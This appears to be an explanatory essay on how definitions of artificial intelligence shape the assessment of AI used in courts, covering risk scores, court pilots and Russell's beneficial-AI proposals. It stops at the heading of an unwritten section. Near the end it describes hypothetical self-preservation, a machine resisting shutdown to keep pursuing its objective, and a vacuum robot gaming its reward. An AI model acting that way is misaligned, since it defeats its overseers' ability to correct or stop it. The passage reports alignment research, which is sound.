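# Definitions of artificial intelligence and how they shape the assessment of AI in courts

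## AI in courts and the terms needed to assess it

Courts have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), although it has no single agreed definition. Judges and their staff use it to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date, summarise evidence, look for precedents and draft rulings. The term *judicial AI* covers any such system, whether it helps a court decide a case or decides the case in a judge's place. Definitions matter because when a company or a ministry offers a court one of these systems, somebody (a chief judge, a court administrator or a legislative committee) has to assess whether it is any good. In the United States, the effort to write court rules for AI has stalled partly over how to define the term, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

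Suppose a city court with a long queue of parking-fine appeals tries out a program that takes each file and proposes a ruling. On a thousand old appeals, its proposals match the judges' rulings in 950. Anyone who thinks AI is for copying judges would call the program good. Then a clerk notices that the judges have for years overlooked a ten-minute grace period in the bylaw, and that the program's proposals repeat the mistake. As legal reasoning, its output is wrong because it copies the judges so well. The program meets the court's stated goal of clearing the queue by summer. But drivers appeal to get mistaken fines cancelled, and many with a sound defence still have to pay. The assessment of the same program on the same files therefore depends on what the assessor thinks AI is for.

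These standards match definitions of AI in the technical literature. In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort definitions by whether a machine should think or act, and whether it should do so like a person or rationally. Russell later defined AI by whether a machine's actions can be expected to achieve people's objectives. To apply any of these standards, an assessor first has to know what kind of system is on offer and how much of the deciding it does.

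### Kinds of judicial AI

A *risk score* is a number estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. A program computes it from facts such as the defendant's record, and the judge sees it when setting bail or a sentence. The best-known example is COMPAS, a privately owned tool that courts in some US states use in sentencing. Critics object that outsiders cannot inspect how it works, as the Chief Justice of Victoria, Richard Niall, noted in his lecture *AI and the Judicial System* (2025).

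Programmers can build legal software by writing the rules by hand as a tree of questions and answers. Expertius, a system of this older type, advises judges and clerks in Mexico on whether a claimant qualifies for a pension. The alternative is *machine learning*, in which engineers give a program many past cases with known outcomes and the program finds patterns it can apply to new ones. In *Judge v Robot?* (2018), the Australian law professor Tania Sourdin gives the example of a program that Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It predicted outcomes correctly 79% of the time on average. Sourdin also cites the legal scholar Harry Surden's warning that the method works when the new case resembles the old ones but may fail when the case is novel or the past cases are few.

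A *large language model* is a machine-learning system trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent text, one likely piece at a time. Courts use such models mainly for research and drafting. The Singapore Judiciary has developed one with the company Harvey that summarises case documents in small claims for the magistrate and for people without a lawyer. In California, judges and staff are trying out a tool from the company Learned Hand, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, research attorneys in Riverside County use it for memos but not for drafting tentative rulings, while in Los Angeles it helps draft both. Likely text can be false, and language models sometimes cite cases that do not exist. New York state senator Michelle Hinchey has introduced a bill that would forbid judges to use fabricated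 legal authority in their decisions, according to the Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026).

Risk scores and language models usually serve as *advisory tools*, whose output a human judge may accept or reject. A judge's departure from a recommendation is called an *override*. In a *deciding system*, the output is itself the ruling. A person may review it later on appeal, but nobody has to approve it before it takes effect. The British government planned something close to this for England and Wales, an automatic online conviction with a standard penalty, but dropped the plan in 2017. Whether a system advises or decides depends on the court's procedure, not on the software, so a short hand-written rule can decide cases while a very capable language model only advises.

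### Support and replacement

Sourdin's work is the usual starting point for the distinction between AI that supports a judge and AI that replaces one. Her 2018 article describes three levels of technology in the justice system. *Supportive* technology informs and advises people, *replacement* technology takes over activities that people used to carry out, and *disruptive* technology changes how judges work and allows quite different forms of justice. The term "replacement" can mislead, since Sourdin's examples include video hearings, which replace the courtroom but not the judge. Niall adopts the plainer terms from her 2021 book, which range from "supportive Judge AI" to "Judge AI".

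A scale runs between those ends, because judging consists of many tasks and a court can hand over any number of them. The table arranges some of the tasks that Sourdin and Niall discuss.

| What the AI produces | What is left to the judge |
|---|---|
| A transcript, or files sorted by urgency | The whole decision |
| A summary or chronology of the evidence | Findings of fact, made partly from the summary |
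| A recommended sentence or range | The choice, made with the recommendation in view |
| A full draft judgment | Checking, rewriting or rejecting the draft |
| The ruling | Appeals, if anyone brings one |

Some authors use fewer levels. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision Making*, an article on the European approach, contrasts two models, supportive and substitutive. *AI Jurisprudence*, which covers American courts, has three tiers: AI-Assisted, AI-Led and AI-Automated judges. The middle tier is a useful addition because much of what courts now test is hard to place at either end.

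It is hard to place because the tasks overlap. Niall argues that summarising evidence, finding facts and writing reasons form a single job. A summary emphasises some evidence and omits other evidence, so a judge who works from one may reach different findings from a judge who worked through the evidence itself. Niall concedes that judges have long relied on chronologies and lists of issues, and that a language model can footnote its summary so that the judge can check the source.

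Sourdin and Niall disagree about drafting. Sourdin counts a machine-written draft judgment as support, provided the judge uses it to produce their own reasons. Niall says that having AI draft a complete judgment would be "an abdication of duty", because for many judges writing is part of how they make up their minds. Niall also holds that a score or recommendation in sentencing goes beyond support and into the exercise of the judge's discretion. If that is right, a risk score sits further along the scale than it appears to. One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters, the newsroom behind the LAist story, that courts might take the tool's first analysis as a reference point and "get stuck" to it.

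An assessor therefore needs to find out whether a judge is formally allowed to reject the output, and how much remains to be decided when it arrives. The first question separates advisory tools from deciding systems, while a contract or court rule will rarely settle the second. Sourdin points out that even a complete deciding system would replace only part of a judge, since judges also manage cases, help parties settle and explain the law to the public.

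### How courts use AI in late 2026

The broadest count comes from the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body that keeps a public register of court technology. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) lists 176 tools, most of them European. CEPEJ added 51 of them in 2025, including 33 under decision support, a category for software that summarises texts, extracts specific information from applications or calculates scales for sentencing and compensation. Earlier entries were mostly ordinary digitisation, while the new ones rely heavily on language models. The register is a better guide to the variety of tools than to how much they are used. Some countries report the parts of one large system separately, and CEPEJ found that no country yet systematically collects data on what the tools achieve.

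The courts of Shenzhen, in southern China, use a language model in their daily judging. Their assisted-trial system went live on 28 June 2024 and had been used in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026, according to the business outlet Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). The system summarises the case file, identifies the points in dispute, suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, and drafts the reasoning section of the judgment. China's Supreme People's Court has built it into a national platform, with a pilot in 23 courts before a general roll-out.

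In Shenzhen, the judge first reaches a preliminary decision, the model then drafts reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft. Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the project since its early days, regards this order as a safeguard because the model makes no substantive judgment. But Liu also worries that, because the model always supplies a well-ordered argument for the judge's existing view, it could entrench a mistake that the judge might have noticed while writing the reasons. Liu says there is not yet enough evidence to confirm this concern.

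The Los Angeles pilot is far smaller. It began in February 2026 with six judges and their research attorneys, under a contract worth about $314,000. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the testing uses motions the court has already decided, though the contract also allows tests on live cases.

CEPEJ has received no reports of fully automated court decisions made without human supervision, though this finding mainly concerns Europe. The closest candidate is Croatia's fully digital procedure for personal bankruptcy, but descriptions of it conflict. The agenda of a June 2026 CEPEJ meeting listed a talk on "Automated Decision-Making" in that procedure, whereas UIHJ's *46th plenary meeting of the CEPEJ* (2026), an account by the international union of judicial officers, describes the same talk as being about the automated *preparation* of decisions. Croatia might have a system that decides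 cases if the first description is right, but it has an advisory tool if the second is. The talk's title is not enough to determine which is correct, so an assessor would need to know whether a judge must approve each decision before it becomes binding.

Judicial authorities elsewhere have ruled out AI systems that decide cases. China's top court said in 2022 that AI may never replace a judge's ruling, however far the technology advances. Spain's judicial council issued an instruction on 28 January 2026 that bars AI from deciding cases, weighing evidence or applying the law on its own, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*. Three weeks later, the Philippine Supreme Court adopted a framework under which AI should not replace judicial decision-making, according to Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary* (2026).

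*High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reports that Joanna Smith of the English High Court told a London conference there was "definitely scope" for AI to decide simple matters such as parking disputes. In Shenzhen, some judges who handle small-loan suits have little interest in the drafting tool because such cases need little reasoning. So it may be most tempting to let AI decide the simple cases, where a tool that only advises the judge helps least.

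A prohibition also does little about a judge who delegates a ruling to AI on their own initiative. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that the judge had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling in his case. He argued that a ruling made without human thought is not a judicial act, so judicial immunity from lawsuits should not apply. A federal district court dismissed the suit on 12 August 2026, reasoning that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that this one concerned a case pending before the judge. The court did not examine whether the allegation was true. As Eugene Volokh explained in Reason, the decision means that even a judge who did rely entirely on AI could not be sued for it in federal court, though appeals and disciplinary proceedings remain open. On the facts as alleged, the software was formally advisory, since the judge was free to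 reject its output, but that output wholly determined the ruling.

### Agents, objectives and expected value

Definitions of AI often use the term *agent*, meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The term covers both a judge who hears evidence and makes orders and a program that takes in filings and sets hearing dates. Software companies often use it more narrowly. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Kardeş, Göksu and Yaylalı, 2026) describes "agentic" AI as autonomous systems that pursue goals in complex environments. The Shenzhen courts added a feature of this sort in 2026, which plans its own steps through a case file to answer a judge's question.

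An *objective* is what a system's actions are scored against. People may state it explicitly, as when a court sets a scheduling program to minimise waiting time, or leave it implicit in the rules or the training. For example, agreement with past judges is the implicit objective of a program trained to predict past judgments, because the training rewards nothing else.

Agents rarely know for certain what their actions will lead to, and this is where *expected value* comes in. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. Take a bail decision, and suppose a risk score puts the chance that the defendant will miss the court date at 20%. Suppose further that the objective gives 10 points if the court releases the defendant and the defendant appears, minus 30 if the defendant is released and fails to appear, and minus 5 for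 detention. Then:

- release: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2
- detention: −5

A *rational agent* picks the action with the best expected result for its objective, given what it knows, so here it would release the defendant. If the penalty for a missed date were 80 points instead of 30, release would come to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−80) = −8, which is worse than the −5 for detention, and the same agent would detain the same defendant on the same risk score. The score supplies only the 20% chance of a missed date, while whoever sets the objective chooses the points. A risk score can therefore be perfectly accurate even when no legislature or judge would defend the points used with it.

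## The four definitions in Russell and Norvig's textbook

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. It was an application to the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten researchers could spend two months at Dartmouth College working on machines that use language, form concepts and solve problems "now reserved for humans". The project was based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

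A slightly later definition comes from a mailing list that the organisers compiled after the 1956 workshop. In it, McCarthy and colleagues describe the AI problem as making a machine behave in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Some copies of the proposal include the list, and the definition is often mistaken for part of the proposal. A builder who acts on the proposal's conjecture needs a precise description of some part of intelligence, such as the steps by which a judge works out whether a claimant qualifies for a pension. An observer can apply the mailing-list definition with only the program's rulings and an opinion on whether a person who made them would seem intelligent.

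In his research plan in the same proposal, Marvin Minsky wrote that a machine given a criterion of success or failure can learn by trial and error to show "goal-seeking" behaviour. This suggests another view, with a standard that does not refer to people.

Forty years later, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (first edition 1995), Russell and Norvig sorted the existing definitions of AI. They noticed that anyone who defines AI makes two choices. One is whether to measure success against human performance or against an ideal they call rationality, which roughly means doing the right thing given what one knows. The other is whether to apply that measure to thought or to behaviour.

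| | Measured against people | Measured against an ideal of rationality |
|---|---|---|
| **Thought** | Thinking humanly | Thinking rationally |
| **Behaviour** | Acting humanly | Acting rationally |

When Russell and Norvig contrast "human" with "rational", they mean only that human decisions are not always mathematically perfect. Earlier editions of their textbook quote two definitions from other books for each of the four combinations.

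### Matching people

Russell and Norvig place two of the eight definitions under "thinking humanly". John Haugeland's, from 1985, is the most ambitious of the eight and describes AI as the effort to build "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense". Richard Bellman's, from 1978, describes it as the automation of "activities that we associate with human thinking", such as decision-making, problem solving and learning.

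Researchers who work to this standard need a theory of how people think before they can say that a program thinks like a person. They look for one through introspection, psychological experiments and brain imaging. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built a program called the General Problem Solver, wanted more from it than correct solutions, so they compared the steps of its reasoning with those of people working on the same problem. Jordan and Russell, in *Computational Intelligence*, describe this side of AI as an empirical science, in contrast to the engineering of intelligent machines.

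A judicial AI could agree with judges in every case and still fail such a check. Russell and Norvig recall that early AI authors often mistakenly inferred that a program must be a good model of how people do a task because it did the task well. To know whether a program thinks like a judge, a court would need a record of how judges get from the case file to the ruling, and published reasons are at best a tidied version of that.

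Definitions of the "acting humanly" type do not require a machine to use a human process. Ray Kurzweil (1990) wanted "machines that perform functions that require intelligence when performed by people". For Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight (1991), AI research takes on the tasks that people still do better than computers. Oddly, this means a task stops counting as AI once machines do it better than people. *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Rapaport, 2022) draws the same consequence from Bertram Raphael's remark that AI is a collective name for problems nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. On such a definition, software that transcribes hearings better than any typist is no longer AI, but a court that buys it still has to check whether it works.

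The *Turing test* is the best-known check on whether a machine acts like a person. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to avoid the vague question of whether machines can think. An interrogator sends written questions on any subject, and the computer passes if the interrogator cannot tell whether the written answers come from a person or a machine. In one of Turing's imagined exchanges, the interrogator suggests replacing "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet with "a spring day", and the respondent objects that it would not scan. Russell and Norvig note that to pass, a computer would have to handle language, store knowledge, reason with it and learn. Eugene Volokh has since adapted the idea for AI judges.

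We learn more about a machine when it passes the Turing test than when it fails. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, calls the test one-sided because a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about people to imitate one. Turing had conceded this, and Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, points out that he offered the test as a sufficient condition for thinking, not a necessary one. Whether a machine passes also depends on who is judging. McCarthy notes that in restricted versions of the test, some people readily took a rather dumb program for an intelligent one.

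Good imitation also has to include human faults. In another of Turing's exchanges, the witness is asked to add two five-digit numbers, pauses for about thirty seconds and gives an answer 100 too low. An instant, correct sum would have revealed a machine. The parking program that copied the judges' neglect of the ten-minute grace period did well by the same standard.

Russell and Norvig object to imitation by comparing AI with flight. Engineers achieved artificial flight once they stopped copying birds and started using wind tunnels and studying aerodynamics. No aeronautics textbook defines the goal of the field as building machines that fly so much like pigeons that they can fool other pigeons. The comparison is persuasive for aircraft because anyone can see whether an aircraft stays up. It applies to courts only if people can recognize a good ruling without asking what judges would have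 done, and lawyers disagree about how far that is possible. Similarity to judges therefore remains a more tempting standard for judicial AI than similarity to birds was for aircraft.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening chapter of their AI textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth quote Barbara Grosz's proposal for a variant of Turing's test that is closer to working life. The test is whether a computer could work in a team, over the long term and in changing conditions, without its colleagues noticing that it was not human. Such a computer would have to know when to ask a question and when to do nothing. These habits are useful in a research attorney, but a short written interrogation would hardly reveal them.

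### Reasoning correctly

Eugene Charniak and Drew McDermott (1985) defined AI as "the study of mental faculties through the use of computational models". For Patrick Winston (1992) it was the study of the "computations that make it possible to perceive, reason, and act". Russell and Norvig file both under thinking rationally, an approach that goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. These are patterns of argument that always lead from true premises to a true conclusion. A parking appeal can fit the pattern:

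- A driver who overstays by less than ten minutes owes no fine.
- This driver overstayed by seven minutes.
- Therefore this driver owes no fine.

An assessor checks reasoning of this kind step by step, without asking what a person would have concluded or how they would have reached that conclusion. The Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, produced proofs that can be checked this way. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Artificial Intelligence*, it proved the law of contraposition, which lets a reasoner infer "if not q then not p" from "if p then q".

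By 1965 programs could in principle solve any solvable problem stated in logical notation. In practice, a problem with only a few hundred facts could use up a computer's resources if the program had no guidance on which steps to try first. Much of what people know is also too uncertain to state in this notation. If the parking meter's clock was unreliable, for example, the evidence might make it 70% likely that the driver was within the ten minutes. Probability theory can produce and update that figure, but the figure doesn't determine whether the fine should stand.

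Valid reasoning can also fail because it leaves out relevant facts. McCarthy's example is MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. It did better than medical students or practising doctors, provided its users observed its limits. MYCIN had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, hospitals or death. Hand-written legal software has the same weakness, since a tree of questions cannot take account of a fact that nobody wrote a question for.

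### Acting for the best expected result

Philosophers separate rational belief from rational decision, and *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) links that distinction to the one between reasoning and behaviour in AI. A rational belief needs supporting reasons and a reliable process behind it, so a lucky guess about when the driver arrived does not qualify. A rational decision also needs a view of which results are better.

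One of the four definitions describes AI as acting rationally. Its sources include Poole and colleagues (1998), who described their subject as "the study of the design of intelligent agents", and Nils Nilsson (1998), who wrote of intelligent behaviour in artefacts. Russell and Norvig adopted the same view, and by their second edition in 2003 they defined AI as the study of how to design rational agents.

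An assessor checks such an agent by its average score over many runs, because chance can make any single run misleading. In the earlier bail example, release was the rational choice at a 20% risk of a missed court date, even if the defendant then disappears. Over 100 such releases, about 80 defendants would appear and 20 would not, which gives 80 × 10 + 20 × (−30) = 200 points, or 2 per release. If the average over many releases were much lower, the assessor would have reason to doubt the 20% estimate.

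Russell and Norvig prefer the rational-agent approach for two reasons. First, it is more general than the logical approach, because correct inference is only one way of acting rationally. For example, someone who touches a hot stove does better to recoil by reflex than to deliberate. Second, rationality has an exact mathematical definition that applies to any agent in any setting, so researchers can often work back from that definition to a design that provably satisfies it. They can seldom do this when the goal is to imitate people.

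The argument from generality is weaker for court decisions than for reflexes such as pulling a hand off a hot stove. Nobody asks for a justification of the reflex, but a party who loses a case usually wants to know why, and courts usually have to explain. A designer could score a system partly on whether it gives reasons, but the reasons would then matter only as much as their share of the score.

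The mathematical argument has proved more influential. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still calls acting rationally the easiest of the four to formalise and the two thinking definitions far more contentious. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) report that Latanya Sweeney sorted 996 works cited in Russell and Norvig's textbook and found that 987 pursued rational thought or behaviour. That figure probably overstates the consensus, since Russell and Norvig chose the works and favour the rational side. But Krafft and colleagues also surveyed AI researchers, 98 in one survey and 86 in another, and found that they preferred definitions based on technical function, whereas policy documents tended to compare machines with human thinking and behaviour.

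Krafft and colleagues argue that definitions based on human likeness best fit hypothetical future machines, while functional definitions cover more of the technology already in use. An official looking for artificial judges could easily overlook a risk score because it doesn't talk or reason like a person.

Russell and Norvig use the term *standard model* for the usual way of building rational agents, in which people specify the objective in full and the machine optimises it. In the fourth edition they add that this model is probably not the right one in the long run, a view that leads to Russell's later definition.

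### Limited rationality

No agent can always find the best action in a complicated setting, because the calculation would take too long. *Limited rationality* means acting appropriately when there is no time for all the computation one might like. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell describes a more exact version called *bounded optimality*. The bounded optimal program is the best one for a particular machine and environment, given that the machine can do only a certain amount of computation before the world changes.

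A court might have to decide 100 parking appeals overnight. One program studies every document and rules correctly 98% of the time, but finishes only 50 appeals. A faster program reads only the form and the photograph, rules correctly 90% of the time and finishes all 100. If each correct ruling by morning earns one point, the careful program scores 49 and the faster one 90. If each wrong ruling also loses 10 points, and appeals left until the next day lose none, the careful program scores 49 − 10 = 39 and the faster one 90 − 100 = −10. An assessor would therefore need to consider the deadline and the penalty for mistakes as well as each program's accuracy and speed.

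Bounded optimality is defined relative to a particular machine, so an upgrade can change which program is best. Russell anticipated this problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a looser version in which a program is along the right lines if, on a fast enough machine, its worst-case performance would be as good as that of any other program. Both versions are of some use to a court that buys software to use for several years, because it needs to know how the program performs on its current computers and whether the design is worth keeping.

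Wang sees a loophole in any standard that only requires an agent to work within limits, because the agent can meet it by accepting only the tasks it can already handle. A vendor could do much the same in a pilot by giving the program straightforward appeals and leaving the difficult ones to the judges. The program's accuracy on those appeals would be genuine, but the court could infer little from it about how the program would perform on the whole caseload.

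### AI as a simulation of rational decisions

Calling AI a simulation of rational decisions merges these separate ideas. In the sense of the Dartmouth conjecture, simulating something means reproducing what it does from a precise description. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, gives a modern form of this idea, in which a process is computable if some algorithm produces the same outputs from the same inputs, whether or not the original works by computation. In a court, a *simulation of judgment* is therefore a system that produces the output a judge would, whatever process it uses.

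The word "decisions" places the phrase in the behaviour row of the table, and "rational" places it in the right-hand column. But "simulation" fits the left-hand column, because a simulation is judged by how closely it resembles an original, and the decision-makers available to copy are people. So the phrase combines acting rationally with acting humanly. A program can do both when the judges decide rationally, but when they overlook a grace period, it cannot simulate their decisions and also make rational ones.

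Rapaport notes that the Dartmouth conjecture does not require the thing being simulated to be human. If it is an ideal decision-maker, the conflict disappears, though "simulation" then adds little to "acting rationally". McCarthy said AI is about simulating human intelligence "sometimes but not always or even usually". Anyone who reads the phrase in a sales brochure has good reason to ask whose decisions the system simulates and how the vendor knows they were rational.

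"Simulation" can also suggest a fake. Poole and Mackworth use the example of a tsunami to distinguish *artificial* from *fake*. A wave that people cause with an explosion is artificial but real, while one made with computer graphics is fake. They hold that intelligence cannot be faked, because acting intelligently is being intelligent. But whether an output is a real, binding ruling depends on whether a court's procedure gives it effect, not on how intelligent it is.

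### Where the four-way split runs into trouble

Calling a system rational says nothing definite until someone specifies its objective. Two scheduling programs can both be perfectly rational and still produce different calendars if one minimises the average wait for a hearing and the other minimises the longest wait. The mathematics that Russell and Norvig admire defines the best action for a given objective, whether that objective is sensible or terrible. A vendor who says that a product "makes rational decisions" without stating its objective has therefore left out what a court most needs to know.

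Language models are hard to classify for a different reason. They first learn to imitate text written mostly by people, which puts them in the human column. Developers then usually train them further towards answers that score well, and users give them goals to pursue. The feature that the Shenzhen courts added in 2026 plans its own steps through a case file, so it belongs in the rational column even though its underlying model learned by imitation. An assessor who treats such a system purely as an imitator may not check what goal it is pursuing, and one who treats it purely as a rational agent may not expect it to reproduce a common human mistake.

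The distinction between thought and behaviour is also blurred. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) keeps the four categories but observes that acting surely requires some thinking. Russell and Norvig quote Charniak and McDermott's definition under thinking rationally, while the Stanford Encyclopedia reads them as apparently endorsing the human-centred views. The four categories are therefore more useful for asking questions about a system than for classifying it.

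Wang goes further and sorts definitions differently. In Wang's scheme an agent has percepts (what it takes in), internal states and actions, and each definition says which of these a computer must share with a person:

- *Structure*: similar percepts lead to similar internal states and similar actions, as in a simulated brain.
- *Behaviour*: the percepts and actions are similar, and the states may be anything.
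- *Capability*: the computer reaches similar solutions to particular problems.
- *Function*: the computer has a similar way of getting from problem to solution in one mental skill, such as learning or planning.
- *Principle*: a similar general rule, such as a form of rationality, leads from the agent's whole experience to its whole behaviour.

This list separates two things that Russell and Norvig group under acting humanly. The Turing test concerns behaviour, whereas Kurzweil's definition concerns capability, since a machine can perform a function that takes intelligence without seeming human. A court might well want a system that resolves small claims as successfully as a judge does and not care whether it sounds like one.

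Wang also argues that these approaches do not all lead to the same result, because each definition sets its own goal, and progress towards one may bring no progress towards another. In the parking program, for example, improving agreement with the judges did not improve the legal reasoning. Even an accurate simulation of a brain would not automatically behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on a body and a lifetime of experience. Wang concludes that a project with several goals needs to treat one as primary, or conflicts between the goals will damage the project.

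Wang's own definition of intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has finite capacity, works in real time and stays open to tasks that nobody prepared it for. The opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, so a hand-written pension program would not count as intelligent however well it worked. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply, suggests that success at the task should play a larger role. The reply seems right for courts, because Wang counts an adjustment as adaptive if it rests on past experience, even if it makes matters worse, and in court that could harm the person whose case is being decided. Wang adds that NARS, a system built on this definition, may give different results for the same task because its experience has changed. In a court, two drivers with identical appeals could get different rulings.

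Poole and Mackworth, by contrast, define AI purely by behaviour. In their view, an agent "is judged solely by how it acts", and agents that have the same effect in the world are equally good. Thought matters only because it leads to better action. By this definition, two bail programs that release exactly the same defendants are equally good, even if one bases its decisions on court records and the other on postcodes.

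Many lawyers would find that unacceptable, but Poole and Mackworth have a reasonable reply. If the programs really work differently, they will eventually disagree about some defendant, and the difference will show up in their behaviour. But an assessor sees only a limited number of cases. Looking at how a program reaches its results gives some indication of what it will do in untested cases, so the thought row is worth keeping even for someone who cares only about results.

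### The question each definition sets for a judicial AI

The table turns each of the four definitions, and Wang's, into a question that an assessor can put to a judicial AI.

| Definition | Question | What the assessor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking humanly | Does it get from the file to the ruling by the steps a judge would take? | Its intermediate steps with those of judges on the same files |
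| Acting humanly | Could its output pass for the work of a competent judge? | Its rulings and reasons with those of judges |
| Thinking rationally | Does each conclusion follow from the law and the evidence? | Each step with the rules of logic and probability |
| Acting rationally | Does it choose the action with the best expected result for the stated objective, given what it knows and the time it has? | Its average score with the scores of the alternatives |
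| Wang's definition | Does it cope, before the deadline, with a kind of case it has not met before? | Its handling of unfamiliar cases with its handling of familiar ones |

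## Russell's later definition: machines that pursue human objectives

In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell described intelligence as the ability to act successfully, which meant choosing actions likely to achieve one's objectives. He has come to think that this definition suits people, and that AI went wrong by applying it to machines. An article he wrote for a popular magazine, Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, explains the change with three parallel statements. Slightly shortened, they are:

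- Humans are intelligent insofar as *our* actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives.
- Machines are intelligent insofar as *their* actions can be expected to achieve *their* objectives.
- Machines are beneficial insofar as *their* actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives.

According to Russell, the founders of AI got the second statement by applying the first to machines. The third statement replaces "their objectives" in the second with "our objectives", and "intelligent" with "beneficial". The change to "beneficial" is less noticeable, but it affects whether the statement can define AI.

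Russell argues in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people, unlike machines, are entitled to pursue their own objectives. A machine has no objective until somebody gives it one. In practice, the second statement therefore measures how well a machine achieves whatever its designers managed to write down. The parking program did well by that measure when it cleared the queue by summer, even though drivers with a sound defence still had to pay.

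### How a written objective goes wrong

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model "a mistake" despite its achievements. He argues first that it is difficult to write an objective down completely. Unlike chess, driving has no built-in objective. Russell and Norvig's textbook considers a self-driving car whose objective is to reach its destination safely. Every journey carries some risk, so a car that put safety strictly first would never leave the garage. The designers therefore have to decide how much risk is worth taking to make progress, how far the car may annoy other drivers, and how sharply it may brake with a passenger on board, and they can hardly settle all this in advance.

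A machine built on the standard model pursues its objective as written, even if that objective is incomplete. In the same way, King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he got exactly that. The textbook gives the example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Making the robot more capable does not help, because a more capable robot finds this strategy sooner.

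Russell's main real-world example is social media, where algorithms can maximise clicks by making users more predictable as well as by showing them what they like. In the magazine article he states that such algorithms have pushed the political views of hundreds of millions of people towards extremes. In the essay he makes the safer claim that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation.

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine, they had better give it the purpose "which we really desire". A badly chosen purpose mattered little while machines were stupid, because people could reset them and try again. The last step in Russell's argument is that a capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent the reset, since it will achieve nothing once it is off. As he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".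 The machine would have this reason even without a survival instinct, as long as it had a task and could foresee what would interrupt it.

Some critics reply that a machine would resist being switched off only if somebody programmed it to preserve itself. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already argued in 2008 that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, so nobody has to program it in. His argument seems right for a machine that can represent its own shutdown and try to prevent it. A risk score can do neither, so this last step of Russell's argument does not apply to it. The earlier steps still apply, because somebody has to choose the points used with the score and may choose them badly.

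### Three principles and the assistance game

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed three principles for building machines differently:

1. The machine has a single aim, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out unsure what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

Russell interprets "what people do" broadly. It includes choices, commands, requests and permissions, and also inaction and the institutions that people have built.

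The second principle is unusual because uncertainty about the objective looks like a defect. A machine can often replace its uncertainty with an average. If it thinks an outcome is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 points, it can treat the outcome as worth 5 and act exactly as if it were certain of that value. Russell points out that averaging is a mistake when more evidence may arrive, because the machine could then find out which value is correct before it acts. In his model, the machine keeps receiving information about the objective while it runs, whereas in the standard model people supply the objective before it starts.

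Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already given this idea a mathematical form, now known as the *assistance game*. In this game, a person and a machine both act, and each sees the state of the world and the other's actions. Only the person knows the objective, represented by a parameter θ. The machine assigns a probability to each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Both players receive the same score at each step, so the machine does well only if the person does. The score, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the machine's action a_R and the person's objective θ.

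The older name comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program observes someone's actions and infers the objective that would explain them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using that method alone. A robot that adopted the objectives it observed would try to get coffee for itself in the morning, when it should try to get coffee for the person. The method also assumes that the person acts as if unobserved, but someone who wants the robot's help will often stop to teach it.

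One of their examples shows how teaching the machine can raise the score. A person wants paperclips and staples, with a paperclip worth θ and a staple worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the machine watches, and the machine then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a machine that sees two paperclips and assumes the person is working alone will infer a liking for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 90 × 0.52 = 46.8. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. The person therefore does better to make one of each, which loses 0.04 points but shows the machine that the preference is nearly even. The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning, and both happen because they raise the shared score.

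### The off-switch game

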